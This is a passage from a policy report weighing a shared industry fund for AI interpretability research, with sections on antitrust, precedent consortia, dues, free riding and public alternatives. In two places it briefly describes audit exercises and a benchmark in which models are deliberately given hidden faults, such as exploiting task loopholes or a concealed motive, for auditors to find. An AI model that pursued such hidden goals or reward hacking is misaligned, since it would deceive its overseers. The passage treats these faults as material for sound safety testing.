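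American officials criticized the request. Ferguson, speaking personally, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought regulation and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. By October, companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Officials have been less definite about other cooperation. One senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

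Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption from Congress, which they thought would be badly drafted or soon out of date, but many welcomed guidance from the agencies. At least one was open to a formal exemption for explicit coordination, and another preferred direct regulation of AI because developers' incentives had already proved inadequate. The experts were considering slowing or coordinating releases, so their doubts do not apply to a fund for basic research.

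### Keeping smaller developers out

Ferguson objected that the companies were asking for barriers that would protect them from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic's chief executive wanted to change the pace of a race Anthropic was winning. A company that sincerely fears the technology can still benefit from rules that preserve its lead.

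One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In 1980, for example, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes in its model code. They won by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to this campaign.

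The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is more exposed to this danger than a research fund, because a developer that fails to meet its standards could lose customers. If it required a white-box audit costing $5 million per model, OpenAI could pay with about an hour's revenue, but a start-up with sales of $50 million would have to spend a tenth of them. A 2004 amendment to the 1993 Act gives standards bodies some of the same protection as research ventures if they follow fair and open procedures, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

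A research fund could also disadvantage small firms by charging dues they can't afford, as SEMATECH did, or by choosing only problems that matter to its largest members. An interpretability fund could set no minimum payment, reserve board seats for smaller developers and academics, and publish its tools. Of these measures, publication would help outsiders most, since they could use the tools even if the large developers controlled every vote.

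## Whether a joint fund could close the gap

The nine arrangements below have little in common except that rival companies paid into all of them.

| Arrangement | Who paid | Each company's payment | Who controlled it | Who owned or could use the results | Remedy for free riding | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH (1987) | US chipmakers; the US government paid almost half until 1996 | 1% of chip sales, from $1m to $15m a year | Members, with one vote each | Members first, others later | Early access to equipment | Members' total research probably fell or stayed level; they kept paying after the subsidy ended |
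| SRC (1982) | Chip companies, with government partners on large programmes | About $270,000 a year for SPARC, if split equally | SRC, following the industry's plan | Universities publish; members get licences | Licences and recruits | More than 40 years of company support; no estimate of added research |
| Imec (1984) | Companies 75%, governments 25% (2023) | Entrance fee, then a yearly fee | Imec; customers choose programmes | Depends on the class of result | Licences only for participants | Industry paid about €706m in 2023 |
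| SNP Consortium (1999) | Drug companies; Wellcome paid nearly a third | $3m over two years | Members, by majority vote | Everyone; no owner | Fixed pledges and little right to withdraw | 1.8 million SNPs against a target of 300,000 |
| SGC (2003) | Drug companies, charities and governments | About €5m per five-year phase | Members' board with an independent chair | Everyone; no patents | Members nominate proteins | Beat its early targets; no test of what companies would have done alone |
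| AMP (2014) | NIH, companies and nonprofits | Negotiated, in cash and in kind | Joint committees | Everyone | Only partners shape projects | Grew from 10 companies to 34, always with NIH money |
| IMI and IHI (2008) | The EU and companies | Mostly in kind, to match EU cash | The EU and industry, with half the votes each | Set by IMI's own rules, which universities disputed | Companies draft many of the topics | 439 outputs in IMI's second phase; added spending unknown |
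| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Four developers and philanthropists | One-off, amounts unpublished | The developers' industry body since 2025 | Everyone, under the first round's terms | None | Apparently no interpretability projects among its 11 latest grants |
| Alignment Project (2025) | UK government, developers and others | One-off; OpenAI gave $7.5m | UK AI Security Institute | Grant recipients, with a licence to the project | None | 60 grants; second round unlikely in 2026 |

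### What the lasting arrangements share

SEMATECH, SRC, imec and the SGC each kept companies paying for about 20 years or more. All four gave those companies something they could not get without joining, such as a licence, a new machine, a trained recruit or a say in what the researchers did next. The four consortia also kept mostly to research that was not closely tied to the members' own products. A company that joined SEMATECH or the SGC knew roughly how much it would owe and for how long.

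Ownership varies much more. The SGC forbids patents and imec sells licences, yet both have lasted, so a fund can probably survive without keeping its results secret. Member companies ran SEMATECH themselves, whereas imec's customers have no seats on its board. Governments pay for a quarter of imec's work, but in SEMATECH's later years they paid for none of its regular programme.

An arrangement's survival shows that companies found it useful, but not that it raised total research. Economists have estimated the effect on total research only for SEMATECH, and they found either a fall or no clear change. Successes are also easier to find, because an attempt that collapses early, as Operation Leapfrog did, leaves few records. Still, unlike the lasting arrangements, the two AI funds have neither regular dues nor a remedy for free riding.

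### An arrangement for each kind of output

An interpretability fund would need several arrangements, because its five kinds of output reveal such different amounts to competitors.

| Output | Arrangement | Closest precedent | Who can use the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Grants of up to five years to universities and nonprofits | SRC's projects, with the SGC's rule on publication | Everyone |
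| Software tools | Contracts with milestones, then money for upkeep | The SNP Consortium | Everyone |
| Computing and open models | A shared facility, which members supply partly in kind | NDIF | Researchers with approved projects |
| Benchmarks | A neutral body that keeps the tests and supervises their use | Imec's emissions model | Everyone, apart from the hidden answers |
| Findings about private models | A separate contract between each developer and a supplier | Imec's R2 class | The developer, and everyone for general methods |

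The grants should favour the slow work of trying to explain neural networks fully, which Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's teams have made a lower priority. A five-year grant is long enough for a professor to hire a doctoral student. Separate money for maintaining research tools would let academics count on those tools lasting.

Rival developers may be able to cooperate soonest on benchmarks. Amodei describes an exercise in which one Anthropic team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. A fund could run the same exercise between companies. Its staff would plant faults in open models and keep them secret, and each developer would use its own tools to look for the faults in models it had never seen. The developers would learn whose tools worked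 without having to reveal how their own tools work.

Findings about private models should stay outside the common pool. The fund could still pay a few independent staff to turn such findings into general lessons.

Getting developers to commit is harder. Askell and colleagues say rivals are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, when they share large gains from success and large losses from failure, and when none gains much by failing to cooperate. Frontier developers would share the gains from better methods and the losses from a serious accident. But they don't trust one another much, and a company that stopped paying could still read everything the fund published.

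The fund's contract could deal with some of this. Each developer could sign on the condition that at least three others do. Developers already seem to think this way. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will take the other steps in its plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does. Each member could also pay quarterly and give two years' notice before leaving, and in return could nominate topics in confidence and host the fund's researchers. Members would have one vote each on the broad subjects, which they would set alongside academics and a public funder, and an independent director would choose the projects.

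### What dues of 1% would raise

SEMATECH's rate of 1% of sales is a convenient starting point for dues. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue as $17 billion, and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* gives OpenAI's as $10 billion. The other leading developers belong to larger companies, so their dues depend on which sales the fund counts. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Alphabet's revenue as $127.58 billion, including $30.71 billion from Google Cloud. Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) gives SpaceX's as $14.6 billion, including $7.56 billion from its AI segment. Meta (2026) reported $64.6 billion, mostly from advertising.

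Multiplying each quarter by four gives these yearly dues:

| Member | Narrow base | Dues at 1% | Whole company | Dues at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $68.0bn | $680m | $68.0bn | $680m |
| OpenAI | $40.0bn | $400m | $40.0bn | $400m |
| Google | $122.8bn (Google Cloud) | $1,228m | $510.3bn | $5,103m |
| SpaceX | $30.2bn (AI segment) | $302m | $58.4bn | $584m |
| Meta | No figure | – | $258.4bn | $2,584m |
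| **Total** | **$261.1bn** | **$2,611m** | **$935.1bn** | **$9,351m** |

Google would pay 55% of the dues on the whole-company base, largely because of its search advertising income, and would probably refuse. SEMATECH set a precedent for the narrow base by counting only semiconductor sales. But Google Cloud is a poor measure of Google's AI business because it includes ordinary storage and leaves out whatever AI adds to search.

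The narrow base also counts some money twice. SpaceX's AI segment includes computing capacity it leases to Anthropic and Google. If a customer pays Anthropic $100, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $50 of that for computing, dues of 1% on both sales come to $1.50 instead of $1. The fund could avoid this by excluding sales between members.

The dues also depend on the date of the revenue figure. Anthropic's run-rate, which annualises recent usage and subscription charges, was $81 billion at the end of October. Using it would raise the company's dues by $130 million, more than the low estimate for the world's interpretability spending. Using its 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion would cut them to $45 million. Anthropic warns that outsiders have not verified the run-rate, so the fund should charge 1% of each quarter's reported revenue.

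On the narrow base, $2.6 billion is about 1.8 to 22 times estimated current spending on interpretability, but only 0.3% of the capital expenditure that the five largest spenders plan for 2026. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) puts Alphabet's capital expenditure at $51.4 billion for the third quarter. At that rate, Alphabet alone spends $2.6 billion in less than five days.

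OpenAI and Anthropic's research compute costs roughly 27 to 340 times as much as all interpretability research. If only these two companies joined, paid full dues of $1.08 billion and left their own teams as they were, the ratio would fall to between 16 and 33. That large a change might be too large. If the best ratio were 50 to 1, as in the earlier illustration, full dues would push the ratio too low.

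The ratio would also drift if revenue grew more slowly than compute. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Yet OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Dues of 1% of compute spending would follow scaling more closely and raise about $790 million from the two companies in 2026. But that spending would be difficult to verify, especially at Google and Meta, which use the same chips for many purposes.

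### A smaller start and a cap on each member

The field could not use $2.6 billion well in its first year. At $200,000 to $400,000 per researcher, even $1.08 billion would pay for 2,700 to 5,400 people, and the field has hundreds. Dues of 0.1% on the narrow base would raise $261 million, which is more reasonable. The fund could divide it roughly as follows:

- $90 million for methods, enough for 225 to 450 researchers outside the developers.
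- $50 million for building and maintaining tools.
- $80 million for computing, enough to rent about 3,000 to 6,100 chips for a year.
- $25 million for benchmarks.
- $16 million for turning private findings into general lessons, and for administration.

These shares are a judgement, and the director should be free to change them as methods succeed or fail.

SEMATECH also limited each member to 15% of the members' total contributions. A fund with that cap needs at least seven members, because six could supply at most 90% of the budget. SEMATECH started with 14. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* counts only five developers at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

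For a budget of $261 million, the cap is about $39 million. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would each pay that much, and SpaceX would pay its 0.1%, or $30 million, leaving the fund $74 million short. Amazon and Microsoft, which already back the Alignment Project, could barely cover the shortfall by paying $39 million each, and a public funder could cover it alone. If the cap were based on the five companies' actual payments instead of a budget fixed in advance, they could never satisfy it, because lowering the largest payment would lower the total and therefore the cap.

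With so few possible members, it makes more sense to limit each member's votes than its contribution. Google could pay nearly half and still have one vote. But its departure would then badly damage the fund, which is another reason to require two years' notice.

### Interpretability as a selling point

Anthropic hopes interpretability will give it a "unique advantage", so it might not want to help pay for its rivals' tools. The advantage could be considerable. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can see inside. A developer that could explain its models' decisions would win customers its competitors couldn't serve.

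But a bank would be buying a product tested for one kind of decision, and a published method is about as far from that as a protein structure is from a drug. Anthropic released its circuit-tracing library the month after Amodei's essay, so it evidently thought it could share a method and still compete on what it built. The fund should leave its members to develop explanation products for banks and monitors for a single company's model.

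This boundary could move if customers began choosing models mainly for the quality of their interpretability methods. Members' researchers would then probably publish less, and the fund's director could shift money towards more basic work in response.

### Faster progress in capabilities

Interpretability could also make models more capable, in which case a fund might speed up the development it was meant to make safer. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, gives two examples, though it doesn't present them as a problem. Developers can already edit a model to correct an outdated fact or remove dangerous knowledge, but both kinds of editing tend to damage its performance elsewhere. Better interpretability might prevent that damage, so that developers could remove instructions for a weapon more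 safely and also update their products more cheaply.

A fund can reduce this overlap by asking whether a developer would pay for each proposed project to improve a product. If so, the developer can recover its costs through sales and doesn't need a subsidy. That would leave work such as testing whether a tool's explanations are true, which customers rarely pay for directly.

Some useful capability research would still get through. If everybody can use the results, no member gains an edge, but the whole field moves faster. The fund would therefore need the power to delay or withhold publications, which outside researchers would dislike. Someone who regards faster AI progress as the main danger should want a narrow fund, and could reasonably prefer no fund at all if the reviewers seemed unlikely to enforce the rule.

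### Shortages of access and people

Interpretability may need other things more than it needs money. This objection is largely right, and it is the main reason to start with 0.1% and to ask members for more than cash. If each of the five leading developers hosted four of the fund's researchers at a time, on terms like those OpenAI has given Goodfire, 20 outsiders would have white-box access to the strongest models. Although that is a small group, its access would help the fund far more than another $20 million in dues.

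Training new researchers would take longer. SRC's 2023 call works out to $55,000 to $110,000 per student per year. At those rates, $40 million of the grant money would support about 360 to 730 students, perhaps as many people as now work in the field. Most would finish around 2030 or later, too late for Anthropic's 2027 goal but within Amodei's longer forecast.

AI agents could ease the shortage sooner. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling roughly every month. If agents can run interpretability experiments, a fund can get more research by buying computing time, without needing a scarce expert for every experiment. But experts would still have to check the results, particularly when one model is used to judge whether another is trustworthy. Agents good enough to do this work would also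 speed up scaling research.

### Cuts to developers' own teams

SEMATECH's members seem to have cut some of their own research, and AI developers could do the same. The effect would depend on how much they already spend on interpretability staff and compute, which was estimated earlier at between $83 million and $1,238 million a year. At the low end, a fund of $261 million would add $178 million even if every developer closed its interpretability team. At the high end, cuts of 21% would offset the whole fund.

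Developers are unlikely to close their interpretability teams, because they need people who can study their own unreleased models. Smaller cuts are plausible and harder to see. The fund could choose work that no member was doing, so that members would have no existing work of that kind to cut. It could also publish each member's interpretability head count and computing time once a year, if the members agreed. Public funds that matched only increases in a developer's own spending would also discourage cuts.

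Cuts that only removed duplicated work would be harmless. The fund's managers should worry more if developers move researchers from interpretability to making models more capable.

### Chinese and open-weight developers

Companies outside the fund would benefit from everything it published, but the dues lost from them would be small. Epoch AI puts the revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue, or about $11 billion on the figures above. Dues of 0.1% would come to $11 million a year, which is 4% of the starting budget.

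The competitive effect is a better reason for concern, because rivals are close behind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and a later comparison put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. If a published method also improved performance, these rivals could use it quickly, though the rule against funding product improvements would limit their gains.

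The fund should mostly welcome free riding on safety tools, since a serious accident with an outsider's model could also harm the members. Monitors would help less with open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the monitor. Better methods for removing dangerous knowledge before release would help with both open and closed models. Developers of open models already contribute something in return, because outside researchers depend on their models for experiments.

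A fund that publishes everything could still lose members, because they could use the results without paying. In the four-firm example, two firms would leave. Confidential nominations and visiting researchers give members some reason to stay, but nobody knows whether frontier developers value these as much as drug companies value choosing proteins. If they don't, the fund would need public money or a legal duty to pay.

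### Public grants and tax credits

Governments could raise interpretability spending without an agreement among rival developers. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the US government name interpretability a "strategic priority" in its national plan for AI research. The White House budget office would then tell agencies to follow the plan, agencies such as DARPA and the National Science Foundation would request money, and Congress would decide whether to provide it. AI Forge now does part of this. Direct grants involve no risk of collusion and can pay for work no company wants. But they give researchers no access to private models, can end with a change of government, and add little where they pay for work developers would have done themselves.

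The memo therefore also recommends research agreements between agencies, developers and interpretability groups. Testers would look for weaknesses that matter to national security, and interpretability researchers would try to repair them. Such an agreement could include white-box access, so it would complement grants. However, it would favour work on urgent faults over slower scientific research.

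Tax credits would leave each developer in charge of its own research. A 20% credit would reduce the cost of a dollar of research to 80 cents. In the four-firm example, firms deciding separately would keep spending until *v*/√*G* = 0.8, and the budget would rise from $100 million to $156 million. The government would give up $31 million in revenue, of which $20 million would reward research the firms were already doing. The credit works quickly and needs no new organisation, but companies would have an incentive to relabel other work as interpretability. The results could also stay private unless the law required publication. A company without taxable profits would gain nothing from an ordinary credit.

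### Promises to buy

Under an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if somebody makes one that meets a set standard. A government could offer $100 million, payable only for a tool that found the planted motive in 80% of test models, with few false alarms and no access to the models' training data. Anthropic's auditor scored 12% to 15% in its published test.

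A company that thought it had a one-in-five chance of winning would value the offer at $20 million and spend no more than that trying to win it. Universities and small nonprofits could seldom afford to try, because the money comes only at the end. The standard is also as hard to write as a good research milestone. This remedy suits tools with a clear test and would become more practical once a fund had built good benchmarks.

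The Federation of American Scientists also wants federal agencies to prefer interpretable AI when they buy. An agency would treat a model's opacity as an extra cost when comparing bids. If one company bid $100 million for an opaque system and another bid $108 million for a more interpretable one, a 10% penalty would raise the first bid to $110 million, and the second company would win. The government would pay $8 million more, and every bidder would have a reason to invest in interpretability before the next contract.

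The memo concedes that nobody can yet rank models in this way. Federal contracts may also be too small to change a developer's plans, since about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in the year to September. The preference would matter much more if banks and insurers adopted the same standard.

### A legal duty to contribute

A levy would be the most direct way to deal with free riding among domestic developers. A law could charge every company above a certain size 0.1% of its AI revenue and give the money to an independent research body. No company could gain by staying out, and rivals would not need to negotiate their dues. The levy would raise the same $261 million as the voluntary fund if it covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and SpaceX's AI segment.

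Amodei argued in 2025 against requiring companies to examine their models with interpretability tools, because the field was too immature for anyone to know what the law should require. That argument is weaker against a levy, because a legislature can set a payment without deciding which tools work. The legislature would still have to define AI revenue, and Google would dispute the definition for the same reasons that make its voluntary dues hard to calculate. A levy on sales would miss developers that give their models away, and foreign developers would owe nothing on their sales in other countries. Developers could also cut their own interpretability teams to pay the levy, unless they could deduct from it part of any increase in their own verified interpretability spending.

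Amodei preferred a lighter rule, under which companies would disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. The Federation of American Scientists thinks such disclosures would help but might not be enough to rank companies' efforts. The disclosures would be more useful if they included how many staff work on interpretability and how much computing time they use. Every remedy that rewards extra spending needs these figures, and a government could require them before choosing between a levy, a tax credit and matching funds.
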